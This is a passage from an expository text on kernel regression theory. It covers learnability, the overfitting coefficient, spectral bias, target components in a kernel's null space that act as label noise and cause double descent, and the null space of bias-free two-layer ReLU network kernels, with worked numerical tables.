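The approximation comes next. Simon and colleagues argue that, with many examples and many modes, κᵢ barely varies between samples, and that it is nearly the same for all modes because adding or removing one mode among many changes little. They therefore replace every κᵢ by a single number κ, the effective regularisation. The conservation law then determines its value. With a ridge δ, κ is the positive solution of

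n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ,

and the learnability of mode i is

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

The ridge removes δ/κ from the total. A mode whose eigenvalue equals κ has learnability ½. Learnability is 0.91 when the eigenvalue is ten times κ and 0.09 when it is a tenth of κ, so the transition around κ is gradual. Adding examples lowers κ. Even at zero ridge, κ is positive as long as the kernel has more positive eigenvalues than there are examples.

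Suppose a kernel has three positive eigenvalues, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and there is no ridge. Solving the equation for κ gives the values below. The next subsection explains the last column.

| Examples | κ | L for λ = 1 | L for λ = 0.1 | L for λ = 0.01 | E₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.745 | 0.226 | 0.028 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 0.0293 | 0.972 | 0.774 | 0.255 | 5.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

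The second example adds 0.55 to the learnability of the mode with eigenvalue 0.1, and about 0.23 to each of the others. In general, a mode's gain from a new example is proportional to Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ), so the gains are largest for modes about half learned.

### The test-error formula

We write the target as f = Σ vᵢφᵢ, so that vᵢ² is the mean square of its component along mode i, and assume the labels have independent noise of variance ε². Averaged over training sets, the prediction's coefficient on mode i is Lᵢvᵢ, which differs from the target's coefficient by (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ.

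The coefficients also vary from one training set to another. Simon and colleagues find that the variance of coefficient i is Lᵢ²E/n, where E is the test error itself, measured on test labels with the same noise. Adding the average miss, the noise and this variation gives

E = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε² + (E/n) Σ Lᵢ².

Since E appears on both sides, solving for it produces a multiplying factor:

E = E₀ [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²], with E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).

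The factor E₀ is the overfitting coefficient. If the target is zero and the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the test error is E₀. Noise in the test labels makes an error of 1 unavoidable, and fitting the noise in the training labels adds the remaining E₀ − 1. Subtracting ε² from E gives the error measured against the true function instead of the noisy test labels.

E₀ is large when the total learnability, n, is concentrated on n modes, each with a learnability near 1, because Σ Lᵢ² is then close to n. It is small when the total is spread over many modes. In the three-mode example, E₀ rises from 2.55 to 5.10 and becomes infinite at three training examples, where the kernel has only as many modes as it needs to fit the labels.

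For a target that consists of a single mode with mean square 1 and no noise, the formula gives these test errors:

| Examples | Target has λ = 1 | Target has λ = 0.1 | Target has λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.52 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on one example increases the error on the two weaker modes. The minimum-norm solution fits the label mostly with the mode of eigenvalue 1, which makes its predictions wrong at other inputs. Simon and colleagues show that the error of mode i rises with the first examples whenever λᵢ is below Σ λⱼ²/(2(Σ λⱼ + δ)). This threshold is 0.455 here, and both weaker modes have eigenvalues below it.

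### Spectral bias and task-model alignment

In every row of the table with one or two examples, the error is larger for smaller eigenvalues. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive an equivalent error formula and show that, for noise-free labels, the relative error is smaller along modes with larger eigenvalues at any sample size. This is called spectral bias.

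The effect is strongest when many modes share an eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, a rotation-invariant kernel typically has on the order of Dᵏ modes of polynomial degree k, each with an eigenvalue of order D⁻ᵏ. Kernel regression therefore needs on the order of D examples to learn the linear part of a target and D² to learn the quadratic part. In 100 dimensions, the kernel has 100 linear modes and 5,049 quadratic ones, so kernel regression with a thousand examples learns most of the linear part but misses most of the quadratic part.

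Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, which can reduce the number of examples needed. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) analyses Gaussian inputs in d dimensions whose variance in direction j is proportional to j^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. If the target depends strongly enough on the high-variance directions, its degree-m part needs only about d^(m(1−α)) examples instead of dᵐ. With α = ½, a quadratic component needs about d examples, as many as a linear one needs when all directions have equal variance.

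Spectral bias helps only if the target lies mostly in modes with large eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues call this match task-model alignment, and measure it by the cumulative power

C(m) = (v₁² + … + vₘ²)/Σ vᵢ²,

the share of the target's mean square in the m modes with the largest eigenvalues. If one target has a higher C(m) than another for every m, then it has the lower relative error at every sample size, given the same kernel and inputs. This explains, for instance, why a network kernel needs fewer examples to tell handwritten 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s, although its eigenvalues are similar on the two tasks.

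If the two curves cross, the ranking can depend on n. In the three-mode example, let target A have half its mean square in the mode with eigenvalue 1 and half in the mode with eigenvalue 0.1. Let target B have 90% in the mode with eigenvalue 1 and 10% in the mode with eigenvalue 0.01. With one example, the error is 0.85 for A and 0.39 for B. With two, it is 0.13 for A and 0.29 for B. B's error is now larger because the second example doesn't reduce the error from its component in the mode with eigenvalue 0.01.

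To describe how the error scales, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) uses the cruder rule that ridgeless regression on n points learns the n modes with the largest eigenvalues, leaving the rest of the target as error. The rule is useful for slowly decaying spectra, where E₀ changes little with n, but it can be far off otherwise. For two training examples and a target with eigenvalue 0.01, it gives an error of 1, while the full formula gives 2.83.

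### A tiny eigenvalue is different from a zero eigenvalue

As n grows, κ falls towards zero, so λ/(λ + κ) approaches 1 for every positive λ. A mode with a tiny eigenvalue that is unlearned at the present sample size can therefore be learned with enough data, but a mode in the population null space (λ = 0) has learnability zero at every n.

If the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i² and there is no ridge, κ is about 2.47/n² for large n. The thousandth mode then reaches a learnability of ½ at about 1,570 examples, and the millionth at about 1.57 million. With only 100 examples, the thousandth mode has a learnability of 0.004. The average prediction misses 99% of that mode's mean square, compared with 100% for a null mode, and no realistic experiment at that one sample size could distinguish the two.

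A component that starts to be learned as an experimenter increases n cannot be null. But if the error along a component stays flat up to the largest available n, its eigenvalue must be well below the κ reached there and could still be positive. Only calculating the kernel operator can show that the eigenvalue is exactly zero.

The parity function shows how large the gap can be between what a kernel can express and what it learns from a feasible sample. Its inputs are lists of d entries, each +1 or −1, and its value changes sign whenever a single entry flips. For odd d and kernels of fully connected networks, parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a family of 2^(d−1) eigenmodes. Its learnability is then at most the family's average, which the conservation law limits to n/2^(d−1). Since the test error of any function is at least (1 − L)², Simon and colleagues conclude that the error on parity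 is at least

(1 − n/2^(d−1))².

With d = 21, getting the error on parity below ¼ takes more than 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. This holds even if the kernel gives parity a positive eigenvalue and can therefore express it perfectly.

### Which parts are proved

The conservation law and the bound (1 − L)² are theorems. The formulas for κ, Lᵢ, E₀ and the test error are approximations in general, and Simon and colleagues call their derivation nonrigorous. Their main assumption is that the values φᵢ(xⱼ) can be replaced by independent Gaussian random numbers without changing the test error much. Canatar and colleagues instead use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random training sets. Their result formally describes a limit in which n goes to infinity.

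Taken literally, the Gaussian assumption is false. On the circle, the constant mode always equals 1, and the squares of cos t and sin t always add up to 1. A single training example on the circle shows the size of the resulting error, since the exact learnabilities are easy to compute there:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Exact learnability | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 0.444 | 0.383 |
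| cos t, sin t (each) | ½ | 0.222 | 0.237 |
| cos 2t, sin 2t (each) | ⅛ | 0.056 | 0.072 |

Both columns add up to 1 once each pair is counted twice. The formula divides that total a little too evenly.

Such errors usually shrink quickly with n. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) lists the Gaussian assumption among the sources of error in its predictions, but describes it as reliable even at modest n. Simon and colleagues trace the test-error formula back to work by Peter Sollich in 2001, and *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses the same equations, notes that physicists and statisticians have derived them many times by different means. The agreement between these derivations is some reassurance, though many of them share the Gaussian assumption and so are not fully independent evidence.

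Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, replaced the assumption with conditions one can check for a given kernel. They split the modes at some index m and require that the values of the first m modes not have too many extreme outliers. The remaining modes must together contribute almost a multiple of the identity to the Gram matrix, so that they act like a ridge. Under these conditions, the test error is close to the formula with high probability, and the theorem bounds the relative difference at finite n. The theorem covers zero ridge and targets outside the RKHS.

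For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the relative difference is at most of order d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. This bound is loose in moderate dimensions. At d = 24 it allows a difference of about 45% even without the logarithmic factors, but Misiakiewicz and Saeed found excellent agreement in simulations at that dimension with up to 20,000 examples. Rizzi and colleagues have since verified the conditions for polynomial kernels on Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, whereas earlier checks covered only inputs that vary equally in all directions.

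The formula needs the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which are unknown in practice. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that, under the same conditions, an older statistic called generalised cross-validation estimates the test error from the training data alone:

n · yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (tr[(K + δI)⁻¹])².

It works even at zero ridge, where the training error is zero and therefore gives no information.

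The formulas are least reliable for exact fitting in low dimensions. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, compared real kernel features with independent ones as n grows and the input dimension stays fixed. They proved the same upper bounds on the error for both when the ridge is strong enough, but the equivalence can fail when the ridge is weak or absent. If the features were independent and the eigenvalues decayed as a power of their index, the error from fitting noise would stay bounded as n grows. In their experiments, it stayed bounded for the Laplacian kernel but kept growing for the training kernel of a network with one hidden layer, on inputs from the unit 2-disk.

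Results based on Gaussian features can apply to exact fits in high dimensions, as a theorem of Misiakiewicz and Saeed shows, so Cheng and colleagues are too broad in inferring that these results apply only when the ridge is strong. The theorem requires that the sum of the ridge and the eigenvalues beyond index m not shrink towards zero. High-dimensional kernels can meet this requirement without a ridge, but a fixed kernel in low dimensions generally cannot, because m has to grow with n and the sum of the remaining eigenvalues then shrinks.

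Misiakiewicz and Saeed also assume in their theorems that the target has no component in the population null space. So do Rizzi and colleagues, who justify this on the grounds that any part of the target beyond the kernel's polynomial degree behaves essentially like extra label noise.

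## Target components the kernel cannot express: lost, and also acting as noise

A target component in the population null space raises a kernel method's test error by more than the component's own energy. Canatar and colleagues derive this in the supplement to their paper. If the target is g + h, where g combines modes with positive eigenvalues and h is the null component with energy a², then h raises the test error in their formula in two ways. The kernel cannot express h, which adds a² to the error at every sample size. The values of h in the training labels also act like label noise, increasing the effective noise variance from σ² to σ² + a².

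### Where the second cost comes from

The prediction of kernel regression is linear in the labels. It is therefore the sum of a fit to the values of g, a fit to the values of h and a fit to the noise. Call the second of these ĥ. It lies in the RKHS, and h has zero average product with every function there. For a target that consists only of h, with no label noise, the test error is therefore exactly

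E[(h − ĥ)²] = a² + E[ĥ²].

In the circle example with training inputs 0 and π, the target cos 3t produced the prediction cos t. Each wave has a mean square of ½, so the test error is 1, twice the null energy. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of only ½. The extra error arises because an exact fit has to reproduce h at the training inputs, and the kernel can do this only with modes that are unrelated to h elsewhere.

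To find the average size of this effect, Canatar and colleagues look at the difference between a candidate prediction and the label at a random input. It has three uncorrelated parts: the error on the learnable modes, the value of h, and the noise. Their variances add, so a² and σ² appear only as a sum. Canatar and colleagues then replace the whole difference by a Gaussian variable with the same variance, and from that step on the calculation cannot distinguish h from noise. In the notation of the learnability formula, the error measured against the true function is

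E = E₀ Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + (E₀ − 1)(σ² + a²) + a²,

where the sum covers the modes with positive eigenvalues and E₀ is the overfitting coefficient. The two contributions of the null energy add up to E₀a². The formula of Simon and colleagues gives the same total directly, because a null mode has a learnability of zero and so contributes its whole mean square to the sum that E₀ multiplies.

### A kernel with N equal eigenvalues

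The effect is easiest to calculate for a kernel whose N learnable modes share one positive eigenvalue and whose other eigenvalues are all zero. Linear regression on N independent inputs of equal variance is an example. Suppose the learnable part of the target has a mean square of 1, the labels have no noise, and a² = 0.1. Let α = n/N be the number of examples per learnable mode.

Without a ridge and with α below 1, the conservation law divides n units of learnability equally among N modes, so each mode has L = α. Then E₀ = 1/(1 − α), and the error is

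E = (1 − α) + a²α/(1 − α) + a².

Above α = 1, every learnable mode has a learnability of 1. The model no longer has enough modes to fit all the labels exactly, and the ridgeless fit becomes ordinary least squares. E₀ is now n/(n − N), which gives

E = a²/(α − 1) + a².

| α | Unlearned part of g | Error from fitting h | Null energy | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
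| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.1 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The learnability formula gives the same values below the threshold. At α = 0.5, E₀ is 2 and the error is 2 × (0.5² + 0.1) = 0.7. At α = 0.9, E₀ is 10 and the error is 10 × (0.1² + 0.1) = 1.1. Without the null part, the error would be 1 − α and would reach zero at α = 1.

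These values are for large N. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves an exact version that holds at any sample size for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With N = 100, the exact error at 90 examples is 1.2, compared with the large-N value of 1.1, and the average error is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 examples.

### Why more data can raise the error

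As α approaches 1 from below, the unlearned part of g shrinks steadily while the error from fitting h grows without limit. Below α = 1, their total is lowest at α = 1 − a, or 0.68 here, where the test error is 0.63. With 1,000 learnable modes, training on any number of examples from 685 to 1,187 gives a higher test error than training on 684. Between 900 and 1,100 examples, the trained model does worse than predicting zero everywhere.

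At α = 0.9, most of the error comes from variation between training sets, which contributes 0.99. The prediction averaged over training sets is 90% of g, which adds only 0.01 to the null energy of 0.1. When n is close to N, the Gram matrix has some very small eigenvalues, and K⁻¹y divides the labels' components along the corresponding patterns by those eigenvalues. This does little harm to the values of g, because their components along these patterns are small. The values of h have larger components along them, so fitting h takes very large coefficients. Once n is well above N, the model has more labels than it can fit and averages over h instead.

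This fall, rise and second fall of the test error is an example of double descent. Canatar and colleagues produced it without label noise. Their linear kernel received only 800 of 960 independent Gaussian inputs. The target depended on all 960 and had a null energy of 0.2. The test error, averaged over 50 trials with a small ridge, still peaked.

"Double descent" more often refers to a curve in which the number of examples stays fixed and the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and Xu analysed that version for a linear target of 100 inputs with equal variance, using 40 examples and a little label noise (σ² = 0.04). The target's mean square is 1. The model uses p of the inputs, and the part of the target that depends on the others lies in the null space. If the p inputs are chosen at random, their formula gives a test error, noise included, of 1.04 at p = 0, 3.2 at p = 30, 1.57 at p = 60 and 0.67 at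 p = 100. The first descent is missing because the error rises from p = 0 up to the threshold at p = 40. Past the threshold, each added input helps in two ways. It moves part of the target out of the null space, and it lowers E₀ by spreading the learnability over more modes.

A smaller model can have lower error than the largest one. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also considered a modeller who knows which inputs matter most and adds them in that order. If the squared coefficients fall as 1/j², their formula gives the lowest error, 0.12, with 14 inputs, compared with 0.67 with all 100. In this case, leaving a small null energy adds less error than including the extra modes needed to remove it.

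A kernel's error can also peak at several values of n. For rotation-invariant kernels on a high-dimensional sphere, Canatar and colleagues find that the error can peak whenever n is near the number of modes of one polynomial degree. In 100 dimensions, the first two such values are near 100 and 5,000. At each of these values, the higher-degree parts of the target act as noise, just as a null part would. Unlike null modes, though, the higher-degree modes have positive eigenvalues, which also act as a ridge and can flatten the peak.

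### The best ridge for this model

A ridge δ removes the peak because the model no longer has to reproduce every value of h. To fix the units, let each of the N eigenvalues be 1/N, so that the kernel value k(x, x) is 1 on average. Canatar and colleagues show that the best ridge is then

δ = σ² + a²

at every sample size. It is 0.1 in the example. With this ridge, the error formula simplifies to (1 − L) + a², where L is the learnability that all N modes share. Since L only rises with n, the error only falls.

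The best ridge lowers the test error from 1.1 to 0.42 at α = 0.9, from infinity to 0.37 at α = 1, and from 0.2 to 0.18 at α = 2. The model still fits the training data closely. At α = 0.9 the mean squared training error is about 0.024, for labels whose mean square is 1.1. A ridge of 0.01, a tenth of the best value, leaves only a slight bump in the test error, which falls to 0.58 near α = 0.8, rises to 0.61 near α = 0.95 and then falls again.

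If there is neither label noise nor a null part, the best ridge in this model is zero, and any positive ridge slows learning. If the kernel cannot express the whole target, leaving out the ridge is a mistake even when the labels are known to be accurate, because the null part acts as noise. No ridge recovers the null part itself, so an error of a² remains.

### How far a null component resembles noise

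Repeated labels for the same input have different noise but the same value of h, so averaging them reduces the noise and leaves h unchanged. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Test Error of Finite-Rank Kernel Ridge Regression* (2023) marks this distinction by calling the part of the target that the kernel cannot express "input-dependent noise".

The 960-input simulation does not test whether this difference matters. Its inputs are independent, so the 160 that the kernel does not use carry no information about the 800 that it does, and h is independent noise for the model. The same is true of the exact theorem for Gaussian inputs. These results confirm the arithmetic, but they provide little evidence about kernels whose null part is a function of the same input as the learnable modes.

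The straight-line model with inputs from −3 to 3 and the target 1 + x² is a simple case of that kind. For large n, independent noise with variance equal to the target's null energy, 7.2, would add 14.4/n to the test error. The null part adds more, about 18.5/n, because it is largest at the ends of the interval, where a training example has the most influence on the slope of the line. Treating the null part as noise therefore gives the right rate, 1/n, but underestimates the extra error by more than a fifth.

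The arrangement of the inputs can matter much more. At six evenly spaced angles, cos 3t alternates between 1 and −1, and these values are orthogonal to the sampled values of all five modes of the circle kernel. The least-squares fit is therefore zero, and the test error is exactly the null energy, ½. Independent noise of variance ½ at the same six angles would add about 0.42 to the test error.

A larger test uses D evenly spaced points on a circle and D waves that can be combined to give any function on those points. The model uses p of the waves, chosen at random, and is trained on the target's values at about n distinct random points. The target's coefficients are random, so its null energy is 1 − p/D on average. Belkin, Hsu and Xu solved this case without label noise for n below p. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, added label noise and the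 case of n above p. Both results hold in the limit as D grows with n/D and p/D fixed.

For n below p, the error is exactly what the equal-eigenvalue formula predicts, even though h is a fixed function of the input. The error diverges at n = p. For n above p, the true error is lower than the prediction by p/D. If the model uses half of the waves and trains on three quarters of the points, the error is 1.0, while the formula predicts 1.5. If it trains on every point, the error equals the null energy, 0.5, while the formula predicts 1.0. The true error is lower because h is exactly orthogonal to the model's waves over the full set of points, so h does not affect a least-squares fit to all of them. The discrepancy is negligible when p is a small fraction of D, as it is when inputs can take a practically unlimited number of values.

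Treating h as noise should therefore work best when inputs are random draws from a very large set, the kernel has many modes, and h is not concentrated at inputs with unusual influence on the fit. High-dimensional data often come close to this. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove a closely related result. Under their conditions, the part of the target beyond the first m modes behaves like independent label noise whose variance is that part's mean square. One of the conditions limits how often this part takes extreme values. Their theorem covers only modes with positive eigenvalues, so it does not formally include a null part, although that would be a natural extension.

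*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) lists several proofs of the Gaussian assumption for kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, when the inputs lie on a sphere whose dimension grows with the dataset. For general kernels, it describes the assumption's validity as "not obvious".

### The null energy as a limit

With N learnable modes, n random training inputs and no label noise, treating the null component as noise gives a test error about a²N/n above the null energy a² when n is much larger than N. The excess is still 11% of the null energy at ten examples per mode, and about 1% at a hundred. Except in special arrangements such as the six evenly spaced angles, the test error equals the null energy only in the limit of infinite data.

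If the kernel has infinitely many positive eigenvalues, the test error may not fall to a² even then. For example, if the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i² and there is no ridge, Σ Lᵢ² is about half of the total learnability n when n is large, so E₀ approaches 2. The error on the learnable part can vanish as data accumulate, but the null part still adds a² because the kernel cannot express it, and another a² because it is fitted as if it were noise. The learning curve then levels off at 2a², so using the plateau as an estimate of the null energy would overestimate it by a factor of two.

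## A network kernel with a known null space: ReLU networks without bias terms

The population null space is easy to derive for a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each unit's input. If the inputs are uniformly distributed on a unit sphere, the eigenmodes of the training kernel are the spherical harmonics, polynomials that are the sphere's counterpart to waves on a circle. The null space includes every harmonic of odd degree three or more, because the network cannot express these at any width. In three or more dimensions, x₁x₂x₃ is one such harmonic.

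### A linear function plus an even one

The ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even one, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A network with m hidden units, input weights w_r and output weights a_r therefore computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r max(0, w_r·x) = (1/2√m) Σ a_r w_r·x + (1/2√m) Σ a_r |w_r·x|.

The first sum is linear in x. The second is even, meaning it has the same value at x and −x. An odd function changes sign between x and −x, so the only odd functions the network can produce are linear.

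The gradients have the same form, a linear function of x plus an even one. The derivative with respect to a_r is proportional to max(0, w_r·x). The derivative with respect to w_r is proportional to a_r x when w_r·x is positive and is zero otherwise. This equals a_r x/2 plus a_r x·sign(w_r·x)/2, and the last term is even because it is a product of two odd functions. A harmonic of odd degree three or more has zero average product with all even and linear functions, so the kernel operator sends it to zero.

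This argument holds for any values of the weights, so it applies before, during and after training. Feature learning therefore cannot remove this null space, although it can change a network's kernel in other ways.

In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) proved both the statement about the functions the network can represent and the one about its kernel's eigenvalues when training changes only the hidden layer. In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019) found that the same eigenvalues are zero when training changes both layers. They also showed that the eigenvalues of even degree k fall as k^(−d) for inputs in d dimensions. An even function with at least d/2 bounded derivatives is in the RKHS.

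The null space depends on the activation function. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) derives the ReLU result from the split above and extends it to other activations. For max(0, z)³, for example, the odd part of the network is a polynomial of degree three, so the network cannot express odd harmonics of degree five or higher. With an odd activation such as tanh, a bias-free two-layer network cannot express any even function except zero.

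The restriction can even prevent an exact fit. For example, no bias-free two-layer ReLU network of any width can fit six evenly spaced points on a circle with labels alternating between 1 and −1, the values of cos 3θ. The network's outputs at two opposite points x and −x differ by a linear function of x. The three points labelled 1 add up to zero, so these differences must also add up to zero across those points. But an exact fit would make each difference 2. Random inputs almost never include exact opposites, so the Gram matrix is usually invertible, and the null space then affects the predictions without preventing an exact fit.

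### Fitting cos 3θ

Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units to 51 points from cos 3θ. They kept the random input weights fixed and trained only the output weights. The network fitted every point using only even frequencies, but it predicted poorly between the points.

The reason is easy to see if the angles are evenly spaced. At the 51 angles 0, 2π/51, 4π/51 and so on, cos 48θ equals cos 3θ, because 48 = 51 − 3. The network can express cos 48θ, which oscillates 16 times as fast as the target.

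Training can be very slow to reach such a fit. When Basri and colleagues trained the hidden layer on 1,001 points with odd-frequency labels, the error hardly fell, and they stopped after 1,800 steps. With 1,001 evenly spaced angles, the lowest even frequency whose cosine matches cos 3θ at every point is 998. By their eigenvalue formula, the Gram matrix's eigenvalue for cos 3θ labels is about 30,000 times smaller than its eigenvalue for cos 4θ labels. Although an exact fit to the cos 3θ labels exists, gradient descent therefore needs about 30,000 times as many steps to reach it as it does for cos 4θ, which is too many to be practical.

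How large is the test error once the fit is exact? An idealised calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose the training points are random and dense, and the fit copies the nearest label but must take the same value at opposite points. (This ignores the linear part, which is little use for fitting cos 3θ.) Write f for the target. For half of all inputs x, the nearest training point is close to x itself, and the error is about 0. For the other half, a training point is closer to −x, where the label is −f(x), so the error is 2f(x). The mean squared error is

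½·0 + ½·E[4f(x)²] = 2E[f(x)²],

which is twice the null energy. For cos 3θ, the null energy is ½ and the error is 1. Adding examples makes the prediction switch between f and −f over shorter distances, but it does not reduce the error.

The factor of two depends on how the fit behaves between training points. If the fit interpolates linearly between neighbouring labels instead of taking the value of the nearest one, the factor is 5/3, because a line from f to −f passes through values smaller in magnitude. The learnability formula also gives 2, because this kernel's nonzero eigenvalues fall as 1/k², but the formula is least reliable in cases like this one.

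### The learnable set and its complement

Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, proved bounds on both sides of this division. They studied the minimum-norm exact fit of the linearised network, with training restricted to the hidden layer. As the width grows, the kernel approaches

k(x, z) = x·z (π − arccos(x·z))/2π.

Their learnable set consists of the functions obtained by averaging some function g against this kernel, f(x) = E_z[k(x, z)g(z)]. It contains constants, linear functions and every even power of a·x, for any fixed vector a. They also showed that the kernel's eigenvalue is zero for every odd degree from 3 upward and nonzero for every other degree.

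For a target in this set with bounded g, noise-free labels and unlimited width, the error at a typical test input is at most of order n^(−½(1−1/q)), with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. Here q can be any number from 1 upwards, so the rate can be close to 1/√n. At finite width, the bound has a second term, which stays small only if the number of hidden units grows slightly faster than n^(4d−1). For 50 examples on a circle, that means about 780 billion units. This requirement is far stricter than necessary, since the error in the paper's simulations was already low at widths a computer can handle.

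If the target lies outside the closure of the learnable set, the error of the infinitely wide model cannot fall to zero for any n. Ju and colleagues give the distance from the target to the set as the lower bound, but for mean squared error it should be the squared distance, which is the null energy. They also treat odd powers such as x₁³ as wholly outside the set, which overstates the loss. On the circle, x₁³ becomes cos³θ = ¾ cos θ + ¼ cos 3θ, and the learnable term, ¾ cos θ, accounts for 90% of the mean square of cos³θ.

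The simulations used 50 examples on a circle with a little noise. One target was the sum of sin kθ + cos kθ over k = 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the other was the same sum over k = 3, 5, 7 and 9. For the first target, the error fell as the network widened and levelled off far below the error of predicting zero. For the second, the error stayed above that of predicting zero. A real network trained by gradient descent showed the same pattern.

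The result for the second target was almost certain in advance, because the whole target is in the null space and any nonzero prediction adds to the error. The simulation checks the algebra, but it isn't evidence of how often real targets have components in the null space.

### Why most networks do not have this null space

The null space also depends on the inputs. If the data never include both an input and its opposite, we can extend any function on the data to an even function on the whole sphere by giving −x the same value as x. The kernel can approximate every even function, so the population null space then contains only zero. Raw images meet this condition because their pixel values are never negative. Subtracting the average image can create inputs that are nearly opposite.

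This casts doubt on an explanation in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020), which attributes the slightly poorer image results of two-layer kernels to the missing odd harmonics. The paper compared kernels of bias-free networks with two to five layers, using 50,000 training images and a tuned ridge. With kernels for training only the last layer, two layers gave the lowest accuracy, 98.60% on MNIST compared with 98.67% for three. With the full training kernel, there was no consistent gap. Two layers reached 98.49% on MNIST and three reached 98.53%, but on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, two layers reached 90.65% and three reached 90.62%. Unless the images were centred first, the missing harmonics cannot explain even the last-layer gap.

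Adding a bias to each hidden unit is equivalent to appending a constant to each input. The inputs x and −x become (x, 1) and (−x, 1), which are not opposites, so the network can treat them differently. Basri and colleagues calculated the kernel's eigenvalues on the circle without a bias and with a bias initialised at zero. The values below use the same averaging convention as the earlier circle example.

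| Frequency k | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.0563 | 0.0281 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0020 |

With a bias, every frequency k has a positive eigenvalue. In their experiments, the training time for two-layer networks with bias grew roughly as k² for both odd and even frequencies, as the eigenvalues predict.

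In high dimensions, the size of the constant appended to the input matters. *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (Ju, Lin and Shroff, 2022) compares a constant about as large as a single input coordinate with one as large as the whole input vector. As the input dimension d grows, the kernel with the smaller constant approaches the bias-free kernel. At d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the kernel's cubic term is roughly a hundred times weaker with the smaller constant than with the larger one. The experiments used a purely cubic harmonic as the target, with noise-free labels and infinitely wide networks. At d = 2, every model did about equally well except the bias-free two-layer one, whose error stayed above that of always predicting zero. At d = 15, the two-layer model with the smaller constant performed more like the bias-free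 one than it had at d = 2.

**Depth.** A second hidden layer also removes the null space, for a similar reason. The first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so the next layer never receives two opposite inputs. Ju and colleagues proved that a bias-free network with three layers can learn every polynomial, odd or even, when training changes only the middle layer. In the kernel, the first hidden layer turns the inner product u = x·x′ into

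ρ(u) = 1/π + u/2 + u²/2π + …,

and the next layer's kernel includes a multiple of ρ². Multiplying u/2 by u²/2π gives the u³ term that the two-layer kernel lacks.

Bietti and Bach proved that, when training changes all layers, the odd and even eigenvalues of bias-free networks with three or more layers fall at the same rate, k^(−d). The nonzero eigenvalues of two-layer networks also fall at this rate, so in this regime extra depth restores the odd harmonics without slowing the decay. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) adds that, with biases, the limiting kernel is positive definite on the sphere for networks with two or more layers. Its Gram matrix is therefore invertible even for the six points that the bias-free network could not fit.

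### When a null space helps

A null space is useful if the target has no component in it. Suppose the target on the circle is even. Each label then gives the bias-free network information about two places, x and −x, so n examples should work about as well as 2n would for a network with bias. The learnability formula gives the same result for large n: the bias-free kernel learns each even wave as well from n examples as the kernel with bias does from 2n. The total learnability is n for both kernels, but half of it goes to odd waves in the kernel with bias.

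Averaging a kernel over a group of transformations, such as all shifts of an image, builds in other symmetries. Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015), in *Learning with Group Invariant Features*, construct random features that approximate such a kernel. Every function the averaged kernel can express has the same value at an input and at all its transformed copies. If the input distribution has the same symmetry, the population null space contains every function whose average over the transformations is zero.

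In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) analysed the gain for targets that respect the symmetry. Their invariant kernels include the training kernel of a convolutional network that averages its features over all image positions. They found that training an ordinary kernel on all transformed copies of the data is equivalent to using the invariant kernel. Training the ordinary kernel on the original data and averaging its predictions afterwards brings no significant improvement. The conservation law suggests that this is because most of the ordinary kernel's learnability has already gone to functions that the averaging removes.

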